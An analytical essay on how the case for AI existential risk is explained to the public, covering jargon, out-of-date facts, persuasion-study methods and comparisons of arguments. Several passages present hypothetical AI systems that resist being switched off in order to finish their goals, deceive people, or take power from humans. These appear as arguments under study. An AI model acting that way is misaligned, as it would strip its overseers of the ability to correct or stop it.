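Reardon's *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* also leaves out the goals of AI systems. Reardon argues that human intelligence produced nuclear and biological weapons, and that AI will produce more such dangers, and faster, unless it turns out to help defenders more than attackers. Linch grants that this argument is simpler in an important sense, depending on what the reader already believes. But it is an argument for existential risk in general, which includes people destroying themselves with weapons that AI helped them design, without any AI system ever holding power. A reader could accept it completely and still have no reason to believe in AI disempowerment.

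### Advice on jargon, detail and tone

In a forum post about the four-step essay, Linch lists six common faults in introductions to AI risk: needless detail, overly complex analogies, replies to objections that only insiders have heard, commentary on the introduction itself (such as where the author disagrees with Yudkowsky), a science-fiction tone, and too much jargon. Linch admits that the essay has some jargon, some replies to objections, and needless detail that Linch included to make the writing more entertaining.

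Adding details to an argument can give listeners more claims to defend when they repeat it. To show that forecasters underestimate AI, Linch writes that in 2022 the median AI researcher in surveys didn't expect AI to write simple Python functions until 2027. But GitHub's coding tool Copilot, released in 2021, could already do this. The survey answer may therefore reflect how researchers understood the question more than their skill at forecasting. A newcomer who repeats the figure may end up arguing about the survey instead of AI.

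Writers disagree about how to handle objections. Linch thinks the ideal essay would pre-empt them so subtly that readers didn't notice. Sabien answers them openly, and each of the primer's ten points comes with a reply to at least one common objection, such as "we'll just stop before we build anything dangerous". Each approach suits different objections. Answering an objection that the reader has never heard of is a distraction, but Sabien has talked to members of the public about AI risk and reports that most of them believed human survivors would regroup and defeat the machines. An introduction that ignored this belief would fail to convince many readers because of an objection it could have answered.

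The advice against jargon is nearly unanimous. *KISS AI Safety* singles out "instrumental convergence", "Omohundro drives" and "mesa-optimization", and suggests that people sometimes use such terms to show that they know them. It is right that a layperson doesn't need the term "instrumental convergence", but the four-sentence pitch also drops the idea, which connects a badly chosen goal to a struggle over control. Sabien explains the idea without the term by saying that a system trying to make as much progress as possible on cancer research might notice that less research will happen if people shut it down. *The Basic Case For Doom* keeps the term and explains it through money, which is useful for almost any goal.

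Plain substitutes can also change the meaning. The Center for AI Safety recommends saying "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". "Human extinction" leaves out any disempowerment that people survive. "Permanently losing control of our future" would be longer, but just as plain and more accurate. Control and alignment also differ, as the example of the tax-funded state showed.

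Short words don't make up for missing background knowledge. "The old man the boat" contains only words that a child knows, yet most people have to read it twice to see that "man" is the verb. "Nobody understands how these machines work" is a simple sentence too, but it will puzzle someone who thinks that programmers write an AI system's behaviour line by line. That listener may conclude that the programmers are incompetent or that the speaker is exaggerating. They first need to know that developers train these systems and can't simply read off what the training has produced. Linch spends several paragraphs on this, contrasting a pop-up window that a programmer specifies exactly with a model that developers first train on huge amounts of text and then shape into an assistant. A writer can check for such gaps by imagining how a listener would restate the argument, then asking which parts of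 it the text has given them enough information to explain.

Writers disagree most about whether the argument should sound like science fiction. Linch thinks this tone may once have been unavoidable but is unnecessary in 2026. Carlini, in *machines of ruthless efficiency*, says that because the argument for doom sounds like dystopian fiction, many reasonable researchers also dismiss other AI risks that sound nothing like it. *KISS AI Safety* would instead welcome comparisons with *The Terminator*, because the public already knows the story. The tone is hard to avoid when explaining how AI might kill people. Even Linch suggests that data centres might run more efficiently without an atmosphere, and *The Basic Case For Doom* describes "super duper nanotechnology" that destroys the oxygen in the air.

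Most of this advice rests on personal experience and is presented without tests. *KISS AI Safety* says "I have tried it and it works", but doesn't describe how many people heard the pitch, what they believed beforehand or what counted as working. The Center for AI Safety's guide also recommends starting from shared values, listening first, telling a personal story instead of following a script, and offering some hope. These suggestions are sensible for any difficult conversation, but the guide cites no evidence that they work for this one. Linch is more tentative, calling the essay plausibly the best introduction for at least some people and asking newcomers to report where it fails.

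### Facts that go out of date

Linch wrote in February 2026 that AI systems had limited planning ability, often with time horizons of several hours. The term "time horizon" comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

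Linch's figure was reasonable when the essay appeared, but it was soon out of date. In January the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, though with so few long tasks available, the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours. Even specialists struggle to keep up. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the figure would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March was calling those forecasts much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

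A 12-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person about a day and a half of work. It doesn't mean that the model can plan 12 hours ahead or work unattended for that long. The figure comes from software tasks, where answers are usually easy to check. METR's November update included more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations AI models designed for them to be useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

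Horizons in everyday work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. "Several hours" is therefore out of date for METR's benchmark but still roughly right for research inside OpenAI. For an 80% success rate, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference comes from whom METR timed, since a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer.

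Naam's criticism is a good reason not to tell newcomers that AI can already do a day and a half of a researcher's work. It isn't a strong objection to premise 1, because success rates rose quickly in real work too. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimated success rate doubled for two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled for longer ones. A short version will stay accurate longer if it describes this trend and gives a date for any number it uses. But premise 1 also includes strategy and persuasion, which these measurements barely cover.

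Claims about institutions also go out of date. Sabien's primer, which refers to the AI systems of 2024, ends with the claims that there are basically no laws restraining AI developers, basically no powerful people responsible for safety at the leading companies, and fewer than a hundred full-time technical safety researchers in the world. The European Union and California now have laws that cover developers of the most advanced models, and OpenAI lists safety and alignment among its major research areas. A reader who noticed this might distrust the rest of the primer, though its main argument doesn't depend on these claims.

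### Repeating the argument and defending it

A short version is easier to remember and repeat, and it gives critics fewer claims to attack, but it works less well once somebody objects. The comments on *The Basic Case For Doom* include several likely objections, although they come from forum readers who know the subject well. These readers ask whether an AI system's goals would be its own or the ones people gave it, and why it would have harmful goals when companies have every incentive to make it obedient. They also argue that any AI good enough to sell is already aligned well enough, and that engineers can improve its safety step by step, as they have with cars.

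One objection is that developers have a strong incentive to make AI obedient. Someone who knows only the pitch from *KISS AI Safety* can reply that nobody understands the machines and that they lie, which is a partial answer because a product can sell well while hiding a serious fault. Someone who remembers Linch's four claims can give the better answer that developers can't specify what a system will want, so they may fail to make it obedient despite the incentive. Neither person can explain why people couldn't just switch the system off, which is one of the most obvious questions.

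How much these omissions matter depends on what the campaigner wants. The 2023 CAIS statement won wide support without explaining how AI could cause extinction, and trust in experts might likewise be enough to sustain support for a treaty. But people who accept a conclusion on trust have little to say to a friend who trusts different experts, and they may change their minds when a critic sounds more convincing.

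A short explanation can include the mechanism. *KISS AI Safety* claims that climate change is much harder to explain than AI risk, and challenges readers to describe the greenhouse effect in four sentences. One reader did, explaining that carbon dioxide lets visible light through but blocks infrared. Energy reaches the Earth mostly as visible light and leaves mostly as infrared, so some of it stays. The temperature therefore rises until enough heat gets out again, much as water rises in a partly blocked sink with the tap running. Someone who remembers this can work out why more carbon dioxide would mean more warming, but the AI pitch doesn't allow a similar inference.

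One more sentence would fill the largest gap: a system trying to finish a job has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish the job once it is off. This supports only part of premise 4, but it answers the listener's question about the off switch in plain words. Only testing could show whether it would also persuade more people, since a writer can't tell from how convincing it sounds.

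## How researchers test whether a message persuades

To test a message, researchers must choose what to measure, such as belief or support for a policy, and separate the message's effect from everything else that changes people's answers. Most of the evidence on how well their methods work comes from experiments on politics, health and climate change rather than AI.

### From approval to action

The usual outcomes are listed below, roughly in order of how much they ask of a person.

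| Outcome | Typical measure | Why the next outcome may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Compellingness | A rating of the argument from 1 to 5 | People can enjoy an argument and reject its conclusion. |
| p(doom) | A person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | Someone can name a high number without feeling worried. |
| Concern | A rating of how worried a person is | Someone can worry about AI and still think other problems should come first. |
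| Agreement that the risk is a priority | Agreement with a statement such as the one from CAIS | Agreeing doesn't commit anyone to a particular remedy. |
| Policy support | Support for a treaty or a ban, for example | People can support a policy on a subject they rarely think about. |
| Issue ranking, or salience | The place of AI on a person's list of important problems | Caring about a problem doesn't always lead to action. |
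| Behaviour | Signing a petition, giving money or contacting a representative | One easy act may not lead to further effort. |

Ratings of a message are a limited guide to its effect. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis that pooled 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitudes on its subject, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. But existing attitudes may influence the ratings. The National Communication Association points out that smokers already trying to quit may rate anti-smoking messages more highly than other smokers do. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production ranked third most compelling but third worst at raising p(doom).

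In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues found that the most effective intervention depended on the outcome measured. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage from a literary text. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points out of 100. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points, and evoking negative emotions raised willingness to share information the most, by 12.1 percentage points. No intervention increased the effort people put into a tedious task that funded tree planting, and four seemed to reduce it.

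The interventions that seemed to reduce tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. After adjusting for time, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that five other interventions increased tree planting. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the best message for one outcome may not be the best for another, though only weak evidence that persuasion discourages action.

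In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and animal welfare. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving people facts about the issue increased their support for a petition the most but, in the second experiment, was the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Support rose mainly among people who had not already agreed with the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. A count of signatures can therefore reflect existing supporters taking action rather than people changing their minds, and ControlAI's count of messages to lawmakers has the same ambiguity.

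These results don't prove that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, but with so few versions the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), chatbots that beat professional fundraisers at changing attitudes also raised more real donations. But the chatbot in the donation test followed a strategy meant for donations, so the result is better evidence about the persuader than about any one message. Attitudes are a reasonable first guide to behaviour, but a campaigner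 who wants people to act should measure whether they act.

Support for a policy can also be high when the salience of the issue is low. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks AI as a less important problem than war or unemployment.

### Experiments with a control group

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the message and who joins the control group, whose members see nothing or something unrelated. The groups then differ only by luck before the message, so researchers can read a later difference as the message's effect plus random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. If they ask the same question before and after, they can calculate:

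effect = (change in the treated group) − (change in the control group)

Suppose the average p(doom) rises from 20% to 26% among people who watch a video about AI risk. In the control group it rises from 20% to 23%, perhaps because the first question made people think about AI. The video's effect is the difference between the two increases, which is 3 percentage points.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against Americans' existing views on immigration or education, then compared the change in their opinions with the change in control groups. The messages moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, which is a typical effect. Neither tailoring the message to the reader nor turning it into a conversation clearly worked better than a single generic message.

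The main weakness of these experiments is that participants give messages more attention than people normally would. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and the conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Someone scrolling past a campaign video gives it much less attention. An average effect can also hide opposite reactions, for instance if a message alarms half its audience and makes the other half more dismissive. Testing a complete message doesn't show which part of it worked unless other participants see versions with that part changed or removed.

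### How many people a study needs

Small effects are hard to distinguish from luck because people's answers vary so much. The usual rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

people needed per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ (size of the shift)²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. The 16 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm if the message has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real (known as 80% power). If p(doom) has a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point shift takes 16 × 625 ÷ 4, or 2,500 people per group.

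Asking people for their p(doom) before they see the message greatly reduces the number of participants a study needs. If the earlier answer has a correlation of 0.8 with the later one, it accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the later answer. Adjusting for it leaves 36% of the variance, so the study needs 900 people per group instead of 2,500. Subtracting the earlier answer, as in the effect formula, is almost as good and requires 1,000.

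Comparing two effective messages takes many more people than showing that one of them works, so a study that shows both work can easily be too small to rank them. If one raises p(doom) by 3 points and the other by 2, the difference is 1 point. Detecting a 1-point difference takes four times as many people as detecting a 2-point shift, or 10,000 per group (3,600 if the analysis uses each person's earlier answer).

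People who are asked the same question twice may stick to their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found little or no such bias across six studies. A later test with 13,163 Americans, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, found that asking twice consistently shrank the measured effects, but only slightly. For small effects, the gain in precision usually outweighs this shrinkage.

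### Studies without a control group

A pre/post study asks the same people the same questions before and after a message. Without a control group, it lacks the second half of the effect formula, so in the example above it would put the video's effect at 6 points instead of 3. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used this design at a Harvard book talk and lists self-selection, non-response and social pressure among its limits. The design is more convincing when the change is large and sudden and nothing else could easily have caused it.

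An opinion poll measures how common a view is at one time. It can't show what caused the view, and a rise between two polls might come from a campaign, a news story or people's own experience with chatbots. The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts got substantially lower figures for p(doom) from people who chose between buttons, some of which covered very low ranges, than from people who used a slider or typed a number.

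A focus group is a guided discussion among a small number of people. It can reveal misunderstandings and reasons the researchers didn't think to ask about. In discussions described by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter. A ranking of messages wouldn't have shown this. But one confident speaker can sway the others, and so few people can't show how common an opinion is.

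In a dial test, focus-group participants turn a dial as they listen to show how much they approve from moment to moment. This helps a writer find the sentence where an audience becomes bored or hostile. The test doesn't measure whether people change their minds, because they also turn the dial up for things they already believe. Engagious rewrote its script between rounds of dial tests. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect" without a control group or a stated number of participants.

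### What a MaxDiff score means

MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, ranks messages by asking people to pick the most and least compelling from small sets. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, gave each respondent 15 sets of four messages from a list of 18. The method prevents people from rating everything highly, and it quickly narrows down a long list. A simple score is:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

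Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once:

| Message | Picked best | Picked worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 0.40 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 0.10 |
| C | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| D | 5 | 40 | −0.35 |

A is clearly the favourite, but the scores don't measure whether any of the messages persuades. The table could look the same if A raised support for a treaty by 8 points, B by 7, C by 6 and D by 5, or if none of them changed anyone's mind. This is because people who pick a best message must also pick a worst one, so the scores have to add up to zero. D's negative score therefore doesn't mean that it puts people off.

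The scores also depend on the rest of the list and on its wording, as Cadwell (2013) stressed. If a terrible message replaced A and everyone picked it as the worst, D's score couldn't be below zero, even though D hadn't changed. Researchers can't compare scores from different lists without accounting for this. They can sensibly use MaxDiff to choose a few promising messages for a randomised experiment, but the most compelling message may not be the most persuasive.

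### Answers meant to please

A demand effect is a change in people's answers that comes from guessing what the researcher or speaker hopes to hear. Someone who reads a warning about AI and is then asked for their p(doom) again can easily guess which answer is hoped for. A control group solves this problem only if its members would make the same guess, which is unlikely if they have just read about recycling. The music argument in the AI Impacts survey was a better control in this respect because the survey presented it, like the real arguments, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity.

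The evidence that participants in online experiments don't change their answers to suit researchers is fairly reassuring. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect. A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays a less comforting explanation by a researcher named Sood, that the participants weren't attentive enough to respond to the hints. If so, they probably missed part of the messages too, and online experiments may understate what an attentive audience would take in. The results also wouldn't be reassuring about a live talk, where people are listening closely and the speaker is in the room.

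de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated how large demand effects could be by deliberately changing what participants believed the researchers wanted. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider modest. For p(doom), with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be about 3 points, or more than the 2-point shift in the sample-size example. Most studies don't push participants so openly, and a later review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. But a 2-point effect from a study with no control group could easily be a demand effect and nothing else.

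### Who takes part and how long effects last

Random assignment makes the groups in a study similar to each other, but it doesn't make them similar to the public. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk may be unusually open to its argument, or already convinced. In the climate experiment, participants' belief already averaged about 86 out of 100, so there was little room for any message to raise it.

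Members of online panels take surveys for pay, so they are less likely to choose a study because of its topic. Researchers can set quotas so that a sample matches the population in age, sex or education, but quotas don't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how much time people spend online. Bots and careless answers add noise. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a bot check or an attention check, and examined who dropped out partway. Dropouts matter because if people who dislike a message leave, it will seem more persuasive than it was. In their experiments, only 3–4% left after assignment, and there was no sign that particular versions of the conversation caused them to leave.

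Most effects also fade. Across 18 experiments with follow-up surveys, Coppock (2017) found that about half the original effect remained after 10 days. He also found strong evidence that the effects of new information last longer than those of framing, which presents the same facts differently. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a climate study of 2,588 people, found that 32% of the effect remained after a week when people received one message and 83% when they received three. However, three messages didn't persuade people more in total, and after eight weeks only 6–8% of people remained persuaded in either case.

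A survey taken minutes after a video is weak evidence of what viewers will think at the next election. Measuring the lasting effect is expensive, because detecting an effect that has halved takes four times as many people, and some participants won't return for the second survey. Testing whether effects build up over many exposures is harder still. *Dynamic Persuasion* found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, but that a reliable test of accumulation would need an unrealistically large sample.

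### Evidence that a message does nothing

If a study finds no statistically significant effect, the message may have failed or the study may have been too small. The usual test, based on p-values, can't distinguish between these explanations. *Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence* (2020) recommends using Bayes factors to do so. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so it can support either hypothesis.

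Suppose a campaigner predicts that a video will raise viewers' p(doom) by 2 points, a sceptic predicts no effect, and the experiment finds a difference of exactly zero. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 25, the Bayes factor favours the sceptic by only about 1.2 to 1, because a study that small could easily find zero even if the campaigner were right. With 2,500 people per group, it favours the sceptic by about 55 to 1. Both results would be "not significant" in an ordinary significance test.

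The answer depends on what the campaigner predicted. If the campaigner had predicted that any effect from 0 to 20 points was equally likely, the smaller study would favour the sceptic by about 4.5 to 1, because most of that range is large effects that the data make unlikely. Dienes (2015) notes that a Bayes factor requires an alternative specific enough to make predictions. Researchers should therefore choose a realistic range before they see the results, based on the effects of similar messages. Kestin and Soares instead report likelihood ratios that compare "no effect" with whichever effect best fits their data, so these ratios can never favour "no effect".

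## Experiments that compare one argument with another

Few researchers have tested arguments for AI risk against each other. The widest comparison is based on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Katja Grace and Nathan Young, 2024), which sets out each argument in two to four steps and adds one or more objections. Grace and Young then tested the arguments on about 570 Americans. AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI experts, published the results in September 2024.

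### The AI Impacts survey

Grace and Young ran four rounds of their survey, the largest with 500 people, and recruited participants through the online panel Positly. Each person first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again. An eleventh argument, about music production, served as the control. Grace calls the survey "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis or error checking.

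In the main round, 20% of people raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The ten real arguments raised p(doom) by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Answers were already high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

| Argument | In brief | Success at raising p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic. | Top group |
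| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. | Top group |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. | Top group |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, and AI will be like a species with greater ones. | Middle group |
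| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build very capable systems with goals that conflict with human welfare, and those systems will gain power. | Middle group |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, so people will hand most decisions over to it. | Middle group |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how AI systems work, and a powerful system's mistakes could be catastrophic. | Bottom group |
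| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition, which can produce results that nobody wants. | Bottom group |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects tend to bring large risks. | Bottom group |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute a lot to music production. | Third from last |
| Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge think there is a substantial chance of extinction or disempowerment. | Last |

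Grace describes the top group as arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand, and the middle group as arguments about bad new agents. But two of the top three arguments give no reason to expect AI to take power from humans. In the human non-alignment argument, most people lose power to other people, and in the catastrophic tools argument, the danger comes from weapons, as in Reardon's argument. Both could still raise p(doom), because the question was whether AI would cause a catastrophe, not who would hold power afterwards.

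The grouping is also debatable. Loss of control via inferiority is in the middle group, but it describes people choosing to hand over decisions, much as they do in gradual disempowerment. Counting it as a human process would make the pattern less clear.

### How much of the ranking is luck

The main round provides only modest evidence that the arguments raised p(doom) at all. To see this, count each person who went up as 1, each who went down as −1 and everyone else as 0. The average is 0.05, or a net movement of 5 points. Its standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves such a figure, is:

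√((0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05²) ÷ 500) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points

The net movement is therefore about 1.9 standard errors from zero. If people were equally likely to move up or down, chance would produce a net movement at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

Ranking the arguments is much harder. If the survey split 500 people evenly between eleven arguments, about 45 people saw each one, and the standard error of each argument's net movement was nearly 9 points. Even if all eleven had exactly the same effect, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 28 points between the highest and lowest results. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, distinguishing two arguments whose true net movements differ by 5 points would take about 2,200 people per argument.

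The ranking may not be entirely noise, however. Grace and Young began the survey partly because they wondered whether the arguments they found least compelling would also fail with the public. The three real arguments they considered worst (black boxes, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts) all finished among the bottom four of the ten. Three arguments chosen in advance would all finish there by chance only one time in 30. This is some reason to avoid the weakest arguments, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the other six. It also counts slightly against the four-sentence pitch in *KISS AI Safety*, which relies heavily on the claim that nobody understands how the machines work.

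The 1.3-point rise is the change among people who read real arguments, without subtracting the change among those who read the music argument, which makes it harder to interpret.

Grace took the music argument's high rating for compellingness as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise a real argument for AI risk, although every argument had an average rating between 2 and 3. But participants may have rated it highly because the survey asked how compelling the argument was without saying what it should compel people to believe, and it is quite a good argument that AI will matter to music. Some answers were also confusing. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

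### Why expert opinion came last

Campaigners often appeal to experts, so Grace was surprised that the argument from expert opinion did worst. Its wording may explain the result. The version in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives 5% as an example of the "substantial credence" that the median expert puts on extinction or similar disempowerment. At least half the people in the survey gave a p(doom) of 11% or more, so those among them who trusted the experts had a good reason to lower their estimate.

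One reader of the survey suggested that people first state a higher p(doom) than they really believe, then move towards the experts' number. The reader's reason for the first stage was that the world would look quite different if a typical person expected a one in nine chance of extinction. The second stage alone could explain the result. If it does, people who started below 5% should have raised their estimates after reading the expert argument, and people who started above 5% should have lowered them. Someone could check this in the survey's public data.

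If this explanation is right, the argument failed because people listened to the experts, and a different summary of expert opinion might have the opposite effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a larger AI Impacts survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. That figure would give fewer members of the public a reason to lower their estimates. The CAIS statement contains no probability, so the poor result for expert opinion is weak evidence about whether the statement persuades people.

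Evidence from a related subject also suggests that people respond to experts. In two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI. But those messages encouraged a favourable view of the technology, and a warning might work differently.

### Objections without replies

In the first round, each argument came with its objections listed underneath. Of the 40 people who saw the objections, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the objections, estimates rose overall.

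If people were equally likely to move either way, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so this result is clearer than the main round's despite the tiny sample. The comparison between rounds is weaker evidence about the cause, because Grace and Young didn't randomly assign people within one round to see objections or not.

The objections came last, without replies. After the second species argument, for example, people read that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. A defender could reply that elephants can't use their intelligence to build technology, whereas an advanced AI system might. Without a reply like this, a newcomer could reasonably conclude that the argument had a serious flaw and lower their estimate.

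Research on other subjects suggests that mentioning an opposing view makes a message more persuasive only if the message also refutes that view. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found that messages that refute the opposing view persuade more than messages that leave it out, which persuade more than messages that mention it without answering it. *Testing a model of message sidedness* found the same order in an experiment with 17 messages.

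From this research, we would expect unanswered objections to make the arguments less persuasive, but not necessarily to reverse their effect. A reversal is still unsurprising, because the arguments raised p(doom) only slightly without objections, so even a modest reduction could make the effect negative. The net movement of −35 points looks large, but with only 40 people the true figure could easily be closer to −12.

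The same reader also suggested following each objection with a reply. That might make p(doom) rise again, or it might only cancel the harm done by mentioning the objection. The reader thought that either way people would understand the argument better than if they never saw the objections. Sabien's primer already does this, and the research favours it over leaving objections out or leaving them unanswered, though the advantage may be small. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, an experiment on health misinformation, corrections that stated and refuted a counterargument beat one-sided corrections by a statistically significant but small margin.

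### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

Grace and Young also varied how people gave their p(doom), which affected both the starting figures and how much they changed. Young attributes the lower starting figures from buttons to the options "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which made low answers seem more acceptable. It is therefore hard to compare p(doom) figures from surveys that used different formats.

People who answered with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice without remembering it. Some of the 35% who changed their answer may therefore not have changed their mind. This error shouldn't push the average up or down, but it makes a real effect harder to detect.

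People who chose a probability range by button changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number. This surprised Grace, because someone whose estimate rises from 6% to 24% would still choose the 5–25% button. One possible reason is that people who type a probability favour round numbers such as 10% or 20%, so their answers are also less precise than they look.

Buttons can also exaggerate a small change in someone's estimate. To calculate the average, Grace replaced each range with something like its geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of its two ends. This turns 1–5% into about 2.2% and 5–25% into about 11.2%. If someone's real estimate rose from 4% to 6%, the change would count as about 9 points, which is large compared with the average effect of 1.3 points.

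### A smaller test of four texts

In a more recent pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson reached a much more optimistic conclusion about persuasion. Wilson recruited 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and 80 from the online panel Prolific, and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts. They were then asked whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation of AI. Wilson scored answers from −1 for "less" through 0 for "no change" to 3 for "much more".

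| Text | Average time on survey (minutes:seconds) | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story about gradually losing control of AI | 4:11 | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Experts' worries about existential risk | 1:37 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| An analogy between humans facing superintelligence and an eight-year-old | 3:11 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| AI systems that take goals literally, and instrumental convergence | 3:05 | 1.24 | 1.60 |

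Overall, 79% of people said they had become more concerned, and 81% more supportive of regulation. Wilson takes this as confirmation that short texts can readily change public opinion, but the study can't support that, because it had no control group and didn't measure anyone's views beforehand. It asked people to report their own change straight after reading a warning, and three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more" while only one was "less". Those conditions make a demand effect likely. When AI Impacts instead asked people for their p(doom) twice, only 20% gave a higher figure the second time.

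The demand effect should be similar for all four texts, so comparing them is more useful than looking at the overall figures. But the differences between the texts were not statistically significant for concern (p = 0.179) or regulation (p = 0.400), and those for regulation were about as large as chance alone would produce on average. The text about gradual loss of control ranked first on both measures, but it also took the longest to read and was the only one Wilson describes as a story. Its lead, if real, could come from its argument, length or form.

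Together with the success of human processes in the AI Impacts survey, this result is a good reason to test an argument about gradual disempowerment properly, especially as most short versions of the case leave it out. It does not establish that gradual disempowerment persuades best, because the closest argument in that survey, loss of control via inferiority, finished only in the middle group. The two studies also differed on expert opinion, which came last in one and second for concern in the other.

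Larger head-to-head tests of arguments for AI disempowerment are hard to find. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents, but they compared appeals about different harms, not reasons to expect humanity to lose control. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment that varied the tone of an article instead. The fearful version raised perceived risk more than the hopeful or mixed version, but readers found it less credible.

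### Arguments put to specialists

AI experts can judge technical claims, which might make them a better audience for comparing arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people and surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics. Respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 to 5, and their answers formed two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

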